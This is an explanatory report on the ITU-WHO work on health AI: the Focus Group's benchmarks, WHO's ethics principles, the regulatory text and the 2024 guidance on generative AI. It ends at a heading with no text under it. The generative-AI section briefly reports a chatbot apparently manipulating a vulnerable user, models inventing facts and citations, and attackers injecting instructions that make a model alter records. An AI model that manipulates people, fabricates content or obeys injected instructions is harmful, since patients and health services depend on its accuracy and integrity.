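# The Global Initiative on AI for Health and WHO's guidance on the ethics and governance of health AI

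## 2018 to 2020: A focus group for testing health AI and an expert group for its ethics

The Global Initiative on AI for Health (the Initiative) is a joint programme of three United Nations agencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards for telecommunications, the World Health Organization (WHO) leads on public health, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) covers patents, copyright and related rights. They launched the Initiative in July 2023 to succeed the Focus Group on AI for Health (the Focus Group), which ITU and WHO ran from July 2018 to September 2023. Over the same years, WHO prepared its own guidance on the ethics and governance of health AI, drawing on a panel of outside specialists called the WHO Expert Group on Ethics and Governance of AI for Health (the Expert Group).

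The two streams of work share some staff and an ethics text, but their tasks differ. WHO published the text as guidance in June 2021 (the 2021 guidance), and the Focus Group adopted it a year later as its first "deliverable", the group's word for a finished document. The Focus Group wanted a standard way to test whether a health AI product works, and the Initiative has since moved towards practical tools for countries. WHO's ethics guidance covers what governments, companies and health workers owe patients and the public when they build or use such products.

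### A focus group inside a telecommunications agency

The idea for the Focus Group came up in May 2018 at AI for Good, a conference in Geneva. According to ITU's *Onboarding document* for newcomers, the reasoning was that standards for health AI need specialists in both health care and information technology, so WHO and ITU would have to work together. Two months later, Study Group 16, a standing committee in the part of ITU that makes standards (ITU-T), set up the Focus Group at a meeting in Ljubljana. Study Group 16 deals with multimedia, but the project suited it because it already handled e-health and much early health AI was software that reads images.

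ITU's *FG-AI4H Terms of Reference* (2018) notes that machine-learning systems had matched or beaten human accuracy on some tasks, such as classifying skin disease, but that hardly anyone used them at a global scale, for business, legal and technical reasons. It proposes a set of open benchmarks, common tests on which outsiders could compare one algorithm with another, and which might later become international standards. Five of the eight goals concern benchmarks or assessment. Another is to help WHO with national guidance on the safe and appropriate use of AI, though the document does not use the word "ethics".

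Study Group 16 gave the Focus Group an extendable two-year term, and the group lasted five years. Anyone could join free of charge by opening an ITU user account. Participants brought written proposals to full meetings, usually every three months, and answered questions on them. The eighth meeting, held in Brasília in January 2020, had 99 participants and covered 44 documents, according to ITU's *Report of the 8th meeting (Meeting H) of the Focus Group* (2020).

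Between meetings, two kinds of expert group continued the work. Working groups dealt with matters that affect every medical use of AI, such as data handling, regulation and clinical evaluation. Topic groups each focused on a single use, such as malaria detection or dental diagnostics, and competing companies worked together in the same group. The working groups set the requirements, and the topic groups were to follow them when running their benchmarks.

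The work of the topic group on snakebite illustrates what a benchmark involved. Its leader, Rafael Ruiz of the University of Geneva, worked with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, on software that identifies a snake from a photograph. A computer scientist in India trained the best entry on images that AIcrowd had released, and it reached an F1 score of 0.861 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, and 1 is perfect). AIcrowd then ran the same software on images it had kept secret so that developers could not tune their products to them. The score fell to 0.826, according to ITU's report of the November 2019 meeting in New Delhi.

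Open membership brought in many people, but not every topic group got that far. In Brasília, nine of the 18 existing groups had no update, and the co-leader of the one on maternal and child health had just withdrawn because of other work. According to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the Focus Group's final report, there were seven working groups and 24 topic groups by the end, but only 15 of the topic groups had made enough progress to prepare a deliverable.

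### An expert group by appointment

WHO's ethics work began before the Focus Group. In 2017 WHO held an international consultation on big data and AI with its collaborating centre at the University of Miami, led by the bioethicist Kenneth Goodman. A symposium followed at the World Congress of Bioethics in Bangalore in December 2018. WHO's Director-General appointed the Expert Group in September 2019. WHO's digital health and research departments ran the group jointly, and the research department included the health ethics unit.

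According to WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance* page, the expert group's mandate was to identify the ethical challenges of AI, develop guiding principles and a governance framework, and make recommendations for WHO itself, other intergovernmental agencies, health ministries, companies and programmers, health providers and civil society. The mandate did not include testing products. From 2 to 4 October 2019, WHO brought together technologists, lawyers, clinicians, scientists and ethicists to start on the guidance. They reviewed uses of AI in drug discovery, clinical medicine and public health, and advised WHO on the guidance's format and content.

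WHO describes the members as leading experts in ethics, digital technology, law and human rights, together with experts from health ministries. The Focus Group's edition of the 2021 guidance, ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), lists 21 outside members, most from universities and research institutes. None is listed as affiliated with a health ministry, and the closest is probably Roli Mathur of the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body. The co-chairs were Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics. Maria Paz Canales came from Derechos Digitales, a digital-rights organisation in Chile. Officials from the US Food and Drug Administration, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe took part as observers, as did people from Amnesty Tech and the drug company Takeda.

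### How the Focus Group got its ethics from WHO

The Focus Group took up ethics as a separate subject only in September 2019, the month WHO appointed the Expert Group. Participants at a meeting in Zanzibar raised the idea of a working group on ethics. Two months later, in New Delhi, the Tanzanian company Inspired Ideas and Tom Neumark, a researcher at the University of Oslo, proposed terms for one. They wrote in ITU's *Draft ToR for a FG-AI4H Working Group on Ethics (WG-Ethics)* (2019) that existing guidelines on AI ethics were often broad and not always practical for the Focus Group's work. The group they proposed would have recommended practical measures to each topic group and built ethics into the evaluation of products.

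The meeting agreed to have an ethics group but wanted it "aligned / mirroring" the one at WHO, and left its terms and leadership open until the two sides had harmonised their plans. Andreas Reis, a WHO ethics official, supplied the terms in Brasília and became the group's chair. Under ITU's *ToR Draft* (2020), the group would produce harmonised ethics guidance for AI in global health, contribute to WHO's guideline process and share the Expert Group's drafts. A key objective was to avoid duplicating the Expert Group's work. Focus Group members could attend the Expert Group as observers.

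This kept the two organisations from writing competing ethics codes for the same technology, which seems sensible. But it also reduced the New Delhi proposal for an ethical evaluation process to a single line about guidance for health topics, and left the Focus Group relying for its ethics on a panel that had no mandate to test anything.

The two groups' wording had started to converge before Brasília. The first outline of the ethics deliverable, ITU's *DEL01* (2019), is only an abstract and lists Reis among its contacts. Five of its sentences also appear almost word for word on WHO's web page about the Expert Group.

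### What each kind of document can do

The two streams produce documents of different standing. The Focus Group hoped its work would lead to a third kind, the ITU-T Recommendation, which is a formal technical standard despite its name.

| Document | Who approves it | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | WHO, with the Expert Group's advice | Governments first; also developers, companies, health providers and civil society | Advice, which no government has to follow |
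| Focus Group deliverable | Focus Group participants, by consensus | Study Group 16, as raw material for standards; also developers, regulators and evaluators of health AI | Informative only |
| ITU-T Recommendation | ITU's members, through a study group | Makers and operators of technology, and the regulators who oversee them | Voluntary, but can contain mandatory provisions for those who adopt it |

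According to a note at the front of the Focus Group's ethics deliverable, mandatory provisions are outside its scope, and Recommendations should refer to it only bibliographically, as background reading that engineers don't have to comply with. The 2021 guidance therefore gained no legal force when the Focus Group adopted it. It became one of the deliverables, 36 by ITU's count in the final report, that the group sent to Study Group 16 to help with technical standards. Even a Recommendation is voluntary until a government writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract. The Focus Group's terms of reference point to matters such as data formats, interfaces and methods of assessment, and the group never intended to standardise medical algorithms themselves.

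### The same WHO staff, different outside experts

Reis is the strongest personal link between the streams. At WHO, Reis and Sameer Pujari, of the digital health department, led the development of the 2021 guidance and also edited the Focus Group's version. Reis still chaired the Focus Group's ethics working group when the Focus Group closed, according to ITU's list of its working groups. At the Initiative's first meeting, in Riyadh in late 2023, Reis became interim co-chair of its ethics working group, according to the Global Initiative on AI for Health's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting*. That December the transition team suspended all such arrangements until the three agencies had completed a formal agreement.

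When the Initiative met in Singapore in March 2025, Reis was again speaking for its ethics group. Judging by the meeting report (Global Initiative on AI for Health, 2025), most of the update concerned the work of WHO's own expert group. The working groups on data, evaluation, intellectual property and regulation each had a breakout session, but the ethics group did not. For this period, it is hard to tell the Initiative's ethics group apart from WHO's ethics programme.

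Pujari joined the Focus Group's leadership later. When ITU (2018) announced the first management team to its other committees, the WHO vice-chair was Ramesh Krishnamurthy. By January 2021 Pujari was also a vice-chair. When WHO sent the Focus Group its unpublished text that month, *Draft Guidance document* (2021) listed Reis and Pujari as contacts under their Focus Group titles, although both were WHO staff.

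Thomas Wiegand of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Germany chaired the Focus Group throughout, and in Riyadh became interim co-chair of the Initiative. Wiegand had a much smaller part in the ethics guidance, and is listed in its acknowledgements as one of the outside presenters at the expert meetings.

Several other people worked on both sides with less prominent titles. Rohit Malpani, a WHO consultant, was lead writer of the 2021 guidance and is listed first on WHO's 2024 guidance on generative AI. He and Reis were the contacts for a joint WHO–ITU session on ethics in September 2021, which ITU's *Top-level takeaway points* (2021) summarise. Shada AlSalamah and Yu Zhao, both in WHO's digital health department, contributed to the 2021 guidance and attended the Singapore meeting. Alain Labrique, who later directed that department, is not in the 2021 acknowledgements but is named on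 the 2024 guidance. *Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)* (Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues, 2025), an article on the Initiative's priorities, has 18 authors, including these four, Reis and Pujari.

None of the 21 outside experts was a chair or vice-chair of the Focus Group or any of its working groups, and none led a topic group at the time of the Brasília meeting. None was among the interim chairs chosen at the Riyadh meeting or on the list of 151 participants in Singapore. WHO kept the same experts for its guidance on generative AI. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (Malpani, Reis and colleagues, 2024) names all 21, one of them apparently under a misspelt surname.

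Six people from the Focus Group contributed to the guidance as speakers or reviewers, but had no seat in the Expert Group. Wiegand, Naomi Lee and Nada Malou gave presentations at the expert meetings. Lee, then at The Lancet, chaired the Focus Group's working group on regulation, and Malou, of Médecins Sans Frontières, led its topic group on bacterial infections. The other three were among the outside reviewers of the text: Paolo Alcini of the European Medicines Agency, an observer among the regulation group's vice-chairs; Henry Hoffmann of the company Ada Health, who led the topic group on symptom checkers; and Neumark, whose terms for an ethics group the New Delhi meeting had passed over.

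The overlap lies mainly in two WHO departments and the consultants who worked for them. It seems to have continued at that level into 2026, when experts from WHO, ITU and WIPO wrote joint guidelines for health innovators, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. Lists of leaders cannot rule out other overlap, however. More than 1,000 experts worked in the Focus Group over the years, by ITU's count, and members of the Expert Group could have joined any open meeting. The Indian Council of Medical Research, ETH Zurich and Makerere University in Uganda each had one person in the Expert Group and another leading a topic group, and these colleagues may well have discussed their work.

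## 2021 to 2022: WHO's ethics guidance becomes the Focus Group's first deliverable

Before WHO published its ethics guidance, it asked the Focus Group to try out a draft. In the cover note, filed for an online meeting on 27–29 January 2021, WHO invited programmers and designers to comment on a checklist for AI developers. It also invited the leaders of topic groups to apply the principles and checklists to their own medical uses and send feedback. The note gives 30 November 2020 as the date for early comments, so the draft had probably circulated weeks before the meeting.

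### From draft to deliverable

WHO published the guidance on 28 June 2021. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that AI "can also be misused and cause harm", according to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021).

The finished text moves the principles ahead of the draft's discussion of ethical problems. It adds headings on climate change and on "data colonialism", roughly the practice of organisations in rich countries collecting data from people in poorer ones without due respect for consent or privacy. WHO renamed the checklists "considerations" and describes them as only a starting point for local discussion. It also changed "when" to "whether" in a heading about assessing the use of AI, which bears on later criticism of the guidance.

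The Focus Group's ethics working group presented the guidance at an online meeting on 28–30 September 2021, which 127 people joined. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Ethics and governance of AI for health* (2021), the working group planned workshops with health agencies, companies, civil society and ministries, and further guidance on new applications and particular diseases. On 2 June 2022, the last day of a meeting in Berlin, the Focus Group approved the text as its first deliverable, DEL01.

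Most of what ITU added is at the front: a one-page summary, a version log and the note on the document's informative status. The executive summary has a new passage on the text's history and credits Focus Group experts with helping to prepare the document, without identifying their contributions.

The body of the text seems to have changed very little. *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, published in July 2021 by the British charity Privacy International, quotes a sentence about AI and disease biomarkers from the WHO edition. The same sentence appears in DEL01 with the same reference number. DEL01 also still states that no comprehensive international guidance on health AI exists, a year after WHO had published some. It describes UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as awaiting a decision in 2021, although UNESCO adopted it that November. The Focus Group left turning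 WHO's guidance into tests to other deliverables.

### What the six principles ask of people

WHO derives its principles from four requirements of medical ethics: avoiding harm, promoting well-being, treating people fairly and respecting their decisions. Doctors and nurses have these duties towards patients, and WHO argues that programmers take them on too when they build software for tasks that only clinicians used to perform.

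Under the principle of protecting human autonomy, people should stay in full control of health systems and medical decisions. A developer might therefore build software that ranks several options instead of giving one answer, and that lets a clinician overrule it. The clinician should be free to decide whether to use the software for a particular decision, and should discuss its use when asking for the patient's consent. *Informed consent during clinical care*, a one-page case study in the guidance, advises doctors to explain why they are using AI, what data it collects, who else receives the data, and any known weaknesses such as bias. Ministries have to support this with data protection law. Patients who refuse consent should not lose essential services, and governments and companies should not offer inducements to agree.

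Promoting well-being, safety and the public interest starts with meeting regulators' requirements before release. After release, funders, developers and users have a continuing duty to measure how the product performs and whether it harms anyone. WHO also wants careful management of software that may warn people of a disease for which they cannot get or afford treatment, with protection against stigma and discrimination.

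WHO wants developers to be transparent before they design and deploy a product, publishing enough information for the public to debate how it should be used. This information includes the product's assumptions and limits, and the methods used to collect and label the data. WHO also wants hospitals to publish how they decided to adopt a product and how they will re-evaluate it. It says explanations should suit the person receiving them, but acknowledges that making an algorithm fully explainable may reduce its accuracy.

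For responsibility and accountability, the guidance relies on "human warranty", an idea that also appears in France's revised bioethics law. Patients and clinicians evaluate the AI at critical points, both while developers are building it and once it is in use. Professionals, patients and designers agree on those points, and a regulator or other supervisor ultimately validates the work. Human warranty is broader than having a doctor approve each result, since it also gives patients a say in development. When something goes wrong, the people affected need a way to challenge the decision and obtain redress. A hospital has to take responsibility for decisions made with its algorithms even if nobody can explain in detail how they work.

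Under the principle of inclusiveness and equity, if a minority makes up only a small part of a training dataset, developers may have to overrepresent it relative to the population so that the software works equally well for its members. Developers should also allow for different languages, cheaper devices and slower connections. Companies, regulators and health systems should hire people from varied backgrounds.

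Finally, AI should be responsive and sustainable. Users should keep checking whether a product meets the need they bought it for, and institutions need a procedure for fixing or dropping it if it doesn't. Health systems should introduce only what they can maintain, because poorer ones often end up with equipment that nobody repairs or updates. Developers should limit energy use. Governments and companies should prepare for job losses and retrain health workers.

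### Recommendations for law and policy

On data, the guidance covers consent, data protection, sharing with companies, and ways for communities to keep control of their data, such as data cooperatives. WHO wants people to be able to see their health data easily and move it elsewhere. Data from watches and other wearable devices should have the same protection as data from a clinic, since constant monitoring of healthy people can otherwise turn into surveillance.

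Liability is harder because most countries have not settled who is responsible when a medical algorithm causes harm. It could be the clinician, the technology company or the hospital that chose the product. WHO discusses whether an algorithm legally counts as a product, how to compensate patients, and how liability rules might affect clinicians' willingness to use AI. It puts forward one model, "faultless responsibility", in which everyone who took part in developing and deploying the technology is responsible, whatever they intended and however little they controlled the outcome. This is meant to prevent each party from blaming another. WHO also says redress should go beyond money and include rehabilitation, sanctions where necessary and a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

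Under WHO's guidance, regulators decide whether, when and how a technology may be used. WHO says tests should take place under independent oversight in the settings where people will use the product, and should be broad enough to show differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age. It also says governments should ban or restrict AI that endangers human rights or that is introduced in a country unprepared for it, such as one without adequate data protection law. This is demanding, since WHO also notes that regulators in low- and middle-income countries may lack the expertise to assess such products.

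Companies have to respect human rights even where the state does not require it. They should not use health AI for unwarranted surveillance or to sell unrelated goods. WHO considers self-regulation, partnerships with public bodies and oversight of the largest technology companies. It is concerned that some companies may gain too much power over governments, providers and patients. WHO would require technology providers to make their systems work with one another and to offer affordable devices that do not require people to give up privacy.

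The guidance is mainly for ministries of health, but it also covers governments as users of AI. WHO says a government should assess whether AI is necessary and appropriate before introducing it into public services, and should be open to public scrutiny and participation. WHO also proposes impact assessments and discusses model legislation and an observatory to track policy.

The recommendations on benefit-sharing concern who controls large health datasets and who owns the products made from them. Patients, providers and health systems should all gain from the technology, not only the company that sells it. WHO wants AI shared as widely as possible and mentions open-source software as a way to let more people take part in its design.

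An annex contains the considerations that began as checklists. Those for developers cover design, development, and deployment, including later improvement. Ministries get advice on protecting patients, preparing for the technology, and addressing legal and human rights problems. Health providers first consider whether the technology is necessary and appropriate, then consider the setting, and then decide whether to use it.

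### An example: software that reads cervical smears

Researchers from Finland and Sweden applied the Focus Group's evaluation checklist to a study of digital microscopy for cervical cancer screening in Kenya and Tanzania. They found the checklist usable but possibly incomplete, according to ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (DEL7.4, 2023).

Under WHO's principles, the company would have to disclose where its training images came from and what the software cannot do. Clinic staff would need the training and authority to overrule the software, and would have to tell women about its role. The ministry would have to check that the clinics have electricity and a connection, that someone is answerable for missed cancers, and that women with a positive result can get treatment. The International Council of Nurses told WHO in January 2021 that some countries withhold certain endoscopic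 screening services because patients have so little access to surgery.

The principles require the software to be accurate and fair, but do not explain how to measure either. The Focus Group covered measurement in two documents that it approved in March 2023. The more technical one is ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), or DEL7. Its core idea is that a trusted third party should test the software on secret images, as AIcrowd did with the snakebite software.

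The company uploads its trained software to a platform with no internet connection. The software receives only the images, and a separate program compares its answers with the correct diagnoses. Even if the images are secret, a developer allowed to submit many versions can learn from the scores which adjustments help, so the organisers need to be able to limit submissions.

DEL7 also describes two alternatives. In the first, the company keeps the software on its own computers and receives the images over the internet. This protects trade secrets, but organisers need new images for every round. In the second, the software goes to the hospitals that hold the images, so patient data stay where they are, but the platform has to stop hospitals from copying the software or tampering with the images.

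Two basic measures are sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. If software that scores 90% on both measures screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have the disease, it finds 90 of the cases and misses 10. It also flags 990 healthy women, so clinics would need to follow up 1,080 women, only one in twelve of whom has the disease. DEL7 warns that health workers may start to ignore software that raises too many false alarms.

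DEL7.4 takes evaluation from the computer into the clinic. For the smear reader, its main tests would look something like this:

| Stage | What evaluators want to know | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Does the software work on images from clinics that supplied no training data? | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, overall and for groups such as different ages or ethnicities |
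| Benchmarking | Is it as good as current practice? | Its results against those of the specialists who now read smears, or of other software |
| Reader study | Does it help the people who will use it? | Staff accuracy with and without the software |
| Clinical trial | Are patients better off? | Health outcomes chosen in advance, time to diagnosis or treatment, and side effects on the rest of the service |
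| Monitoring and audit | Does it keep working? | Changes from its initial performance, reported harms and the causes of individual errors |

Good results at one stage do not guarantee good results at the next. Software can find cancer accurately without improving survival, for example if patients wait too long for treatment. DEL7.4 therefore treats randomised trials as the ideal, but accepts well-designed observational studies for some lower-risk products. An intermediate option is a silent trial, in which the software runs in a real clinic but nobody acts on its results.

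Monitoring can miss harm because official databases of medical-device failures mostly record cases that someone can trace to a device. If the software wrongly clears a smear, the cancer may be found much later, when it is hard to link to the software's error. DEL7.4 recommends audits that examine individual errors and look for patterns, such as repeated failures in one ethnic group.

These tests make WHO's principles on safety and equity concrete, and monitoring can provide part of the downstream supervision that human warranty requires. The tests do not cover other duties, such as privacy and security, which DEL7.4 explicitly leaves to separate assessments. DEL7.4 also summarizes the ethics guidance but credits the six principles to the Focus Group's own ethics working group, whereas DEL01 credits WHO's Expert Group.

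### Whether to use AI at all

Some reasons for rejecting a product can be measured, such as inaccuracy, excessive cost, or a poor fit with the local language and infrastructure. ITU's edition of the guidance also describes cases in which even an accurate product should perhaps not be used. Software that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes or HIV infection could help people protect themselves, but it could also expose them to stigma, needless anxiety, aggressive marketing by drug companies and, in some places, criminal suspicion. Greater accuracy wouldn't remove these risks, and may make some of them worse.

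DEL7.4 repeats that ethical concerns can rule out an accurate tool, and adds that politicians may use new technology as a reason to close face-to-face services that reached more people. Evaluators can count how many patients each service reaches and estimate what it costs, but someone still has to decide whether the loss is acceptable. Choosing the smear reader's settings requires a similar decision, because a test can show how many extra false alarms it takes to find one more cancer, but people have to judge how many are acceptable.

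WHO also recognises in the guidance that refusing AI can cause harm. Doctors may overestimate their own judgment and reject software that would have saved lives, which WHO suggests could be blameworthy. A country with very few specialists might reasonably accept a product that a richer country would turn down. WHO does not give a formula for this decision, and I doubt one is possible.

WHO asked Privacy International to review the guidance, and DEL01 lists three of the group's staff among the outside reviewers. Privacy International called the guidance very thorough and praised its use of human rights law and its account of bias and corporate power. But it objected that WHO did not challenge the assumption that AI will make health systems more efficient, although there was little evidence for this. It wanted a human rights impact assessment for every application, closer attention to how governments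 buy AI from companies, and regulators prepared to ban some uses. It also argued that ethical guidance cannot replace legislation and enforcement.

The two are fairly close on bans and impact assessments, since WHO recommends both in some form. WHO also warns against "techno-optimism", the habit of reaching first for a technological solution to a complex problem. That warning was already in the draft. WHO goes further in the passage on whether to use AI, where it describes how governments adopted unproven digital tools early in the COVID-19 pandemic and how enthusiasm for AI can draw money away from proven but underfunded treatments.

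The criticism therefore seems unfair if it is about individual products, which WHO gives ministries plenty of reasons to refuse. It is stronger if it is about the guidance's overall direction. WHO opens by recognising AI's "great promise" and later calls its growth in health care "inevitable". WHO says that any gains will depend on managers using them to extend other care, but this assumes there will be gains. In March 2023, ITU's DEL7.4 still reported a shortage of clinical studies, especially long-term ones, and found that developers and health systems rarely published economic results even for widely used digital tools.

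## 2023 to 2024: Joint regulatory work, a successor body and WHO's guidance on generative AI

WHO passed its 2021 guidance to the Focus Group. A later text on regulation came from the Focus Group's own working group on the subject, and WHO published it on 19 October 2023, according to AABB (2023), an association for transfusion medicine.

### From working group to WHO publication

The leaders of the working group's subgroups searched the scientific literature in 2020. The group then agreed on six topics, and a team of specialists drafted a section on each. ITU's *Overview of Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health*, a draft from May 2021, lists two US Food and Drug Administration officials among its five contacts. The Focus Group approved a later version, ITU's *Overview of regulatory concepts on artificial intelligence for health*, in Helsinki on 22 September 2022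 as its second deliverable, DEL02.

WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) reuses nearly all of DEL02. It has the same six topics and 18 recommendations as the edition that ITU eventually published under the same title (2022), and much of the wording is identical. ITU's edition gives the September 2022 approval date, but it has a 2023 copyright notice and cites web pages that its editors consulted in July 2023. ITU therefore seems to have revised it after the Helsinki meeting, probably to match WHO's text.

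WHO added a foreword by its chief scientist, Jeremy Farrar, and a note on conflicts of interest. Four outside experts had declared interests in the subject, and WHO excluded them from the relevant discussions and from contributing to the text.

The Helsinki version names some contributors' employers, including Philips for Pat Baird and Evidation Health for Luca Foschini. Both later editions give their affiliation as the Focus Group instead, which makes industry's role harder to see. The lists also show that some people below the leadership level worked on both the ethics and regulatory streams. Najeeb Al-Shorbaji and Tze-Yun Leong, both members of WHO's Expert Group on ethics, were also outside experts for the regulatory text. Reis and Malpani contributed as WHO staff.

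ITU has continued to use the text. In January 2025 one of its standards committees, Study Group 21, produced a draft technical paper with the same title, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2025). The paper would not make the advice a formal standard, because a technical paper is not a Recommendation.

### What the regulatory text covers

Each of the 18 recommendations begins with the word "consider", and WHO describes the publication as a resource, not as guidance, a regulatory framework or policy. It therefore has less formal authority than the ethics guidance, although regulators from many countries helped write it.

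Developers should write down a product's medical purpose in advance. They should also record the data they used, their main decisions and any departures from the plan, so that a regulator can retrace how they built the product. The amount of documentation should depend on the risk. Because AI software may change after release, developers and regulators should monitor it throughout its life for security weaknesses and bias.

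The working group recommended much the same testing steps as DEL7.4, the deliverable on clinical evaluation that the Focus Group approved six months after the Helsinki meeting. It considered randomised trials appropriate for the riskiest products.

Two further topics are data quality and privacy. Developers should check whether their data are good enough for the purpose, look for errors and bias before release, and find out early which privacy laws apply.

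The last topic is how regulators should deal with developers. The working group wanted regulators to give companies a single, clear route to approval and to act as partners during development. Regulators and developers might even work out the detailed rules together (co-regulation). The group also insisted that regulators remain fully independent, which may be difficult for a small agency that relies on companies for technical knowledge.

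Much of this advice assumes that a product has a stated purpose. A company selling software that reads chest X-rays can define the task, collect suitable images and count the errors, but a company selling a general chatbot cannot list everything people will ask it. Farrar warns in the foreword that large language models are among the technologies entering use before anyone fully understands how they perform, but none of the 18 recommendations deals with them specifically.

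### The Initiative replaces the Focus Group

ITU, WHO and WIPO launched the Initiative on 5 July 2023, and the Focus Group closed on 30 September. WIPO brought expertise in intellectual property, which the regulatory text leaves out. In that text, WHO acknowledges that patents and trade secrets may matter to developers, and says it will join a discussion of AI and the subject that WIPO had already begun. A WIPO official, Mattias Karlsson Dinnetz, is among the contributors to WHO's edition but not to the Helsinki version.

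The Initiative held its first meeting in Riyadh from 30 October to 2 November 2023. Nearly 400 people from 42 countries took part, 42% of them online. According to the Global Initiative on AI for Health, they provisionally defined three "pillars":

- **Enable:** The agencies publish standards and guidance. ITU contributes technical specifications and the Focus Group's deliverables, WHO its ethics and regulatory guidance, and WIPO advice on intellectual property.
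- **Facilitate:** Projects get help to move from an early product to large-scale use. This includes testing, clinical evaluation, shared open-source software and introductions to foundations and venture capital funds.
- **Implement:** Countries and hospitals get help with deployment, including criteria for accepting a product, financing, contracts and ethics approvals.

Benchmarking had been the Focus Group's main purpose, but in this plan it is one task among many. WHO's ethics guidance belongs to the first pillar and is a finished text that the other two pillars can use.

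The participants revived only part of the old structure, naming interim chairs for 15 topic groups, compared with 24 at the end of the Focus Group. The snakebite group was not among the 15. These groups still faced a review of how well they matched WHO's priorities. A working group on intellectual property, innovation and economics had no chair yet. All the groups had until 10 January 2024 to submit their mandates and work plans, but the transition team put the process on hold on 6 December.

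### Who wrote the guidance on generative AI

WHO published its guidance on generative AI in January 2024. It says it had not examined this technology in 2021 because there was no evidence then that such models would be widely available so soon. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

WHO's 2024 guidance covers large multi-modal models (LMMs), its term for generative AI that accepts one or more types of data, such as text or scans, and can produce other types. WHO also counts text-only chatbots as LMMs.

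Reis, Pujari, Malpani and the Expert Group had the same roles as in 2021. Two of the eight external reviewers were from Privacy International, which had criticised the 2021 guidance. Four researchers at Stanford University wrote a section on children, and Yonah Welker, an independent consultant, wrote one on people with disabilities.

The acknowledgements, the executive summary and the chapters on uses, risks and development do not mention any role for the Focus Group, ITU or the Initiative. This is a little surprising, because WHO had launched the Initiative with two other UN agencies six months earlier, and in the summary it calls for stronger cooperation on health AI within the United Nations. There was still some overlap in people, including WHO staff and Vijaytha Muralidharan, one of the Stanford researchers, who was later the first author of the 2025 article on the Initiative's priorities.

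### Five uses and their risks

The first of the five uses is diagnosis and clinical care. An LMM might suggest a rare disease that a doctor has overlooked, or draft replies to patients' messages. Several US health systems were testing such drafts, though staff had to edit them heavily. In a US study of 195 questions from an online forum, evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' in nearly 80% of cases. WHO also notes that some models have passed the US medical licensing exam, but that passing a written test is different from caring for patients safely.

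Another study found that language models invented material between 3% and 27% of the time when summarising a simple set of facts. The figures are for models from 2023, which companies have since replaced. Doctors may miss such errors because they trust the computer, a tendency known as automation bias, and may gradually lose skills they no longer practise. Automation bias could persist even as models improve, since people may check less carefully as errors become rarer.

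Patients also use these models without a clinician to catch mistakes, for example to investigate symptoms. WHO is concerned that chatbots could manipulate people, and cites the case of a person with anxiety in Belgium who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with one. Companies may keep or disclose the medical details that people type in. WHO also warns of "epistemic injustice", in which a model fails to recognise an experience that is rare in its training data and the patient may not get suitable care as a result.

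One doctor reported that note-writing software saved up to two hours of clerical work a day. But a small change in the instructions can produce a completely different record, so WHO does not want most clerical work to be fully automated. In education, students can practise on simulated patients, including some with rare conditions, but may learn false information from them. In research, LMMs can analyse data, draft papers and help to design drugs. But they can also cite articles that do not exist and favour findings from rich countries, where most of the research takes place.

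### Risks to health systems and society

If a whole health system uses the same model, the model's biases can affect care throughout the system. The system may also come to depend on a company that later stops maintaining the model or updates it only for rich countries. Staff who have lost their skills would then struggle to work without the model. Attackers can feed a model instructions that make it delete or change records, and in 2024 WHO knew of no solution to this.

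Subscription fees may exclude some hospitals and patients. Alternatively, poor people could get a cheap chatbot while wealthier people see a doctor. WHO expects a worldwide shortage of 10 million health workers by 2030 and accepts that safe, effective LMMs might help fill the gap. However, it warns that governments could overestimate the technology and neglect proven treatments, a concern it had already raised in 2021.

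WHO also raises concerns beyond health care. It reports that a conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers uses about half a litre of water, and that low-paid workers who remove violent material from training data can suffer psychological distress. It doubts whether some LMMs can ever comply with European data protection law, since developers collected personal data from the internet without consent and may be unable to correct or erase it.

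### Recommendations at each stage

WHO divides responsibility among developers, providers and deployers. For a hospital chatbot that answers patients' messages, the developer trains the general model, the provider turns it into a product for hospitals, and the hospital is the deployer. One company can play all three roles.

The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations, according to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. Twenty of them concern development, half for developers and half for governments and other public bodies. The main ones are:

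| Stage | Companies and health providers | Governments and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Developers assess privacy risks before processing data, disclose what data they used, pay data workers a living wage, and involve patients and clinicians in design | Enforce data protection law, audit early development, require notices that content comes from AI, and fund public computing and datasets |
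| Provision | Developers and providers prove that a product meets the legal requirements for health care | Have a regulator assess and approve products, require impact assessments, and prohibit experimental use outside trials |
| Deployment | Deployers avoid unsuitable settings, warn users about known errors, and make prices and languages inclusive | Require independent audits after release, and use public purchasing to encourage openness |

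#### Public computing and data

WHO argues for public computing partly because a few large companies hold so much power. In 2021, industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. Companies may also drop useful projects that earn little. In 2023, one of them disbanded the team behind ESMFold, a model that had produced a database of more than 600 million protein structures.

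WHO therefore wants governments to provide computing power and datasets for universities, companies and non-profit groups, which would have to follow ethical principles in return. It gives the example of BLOOM, a model that 1,000 academic volunteers, the company Hugging Face and others trained with French government funding. The computing time cost $7 million. WHO also sees advantages in smaller models trained on carefully chosen health data. These are probably a more realistic goal for most governments, since public projects are unlikely to match the largest companies' spending.

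#### Assessment by a regulator

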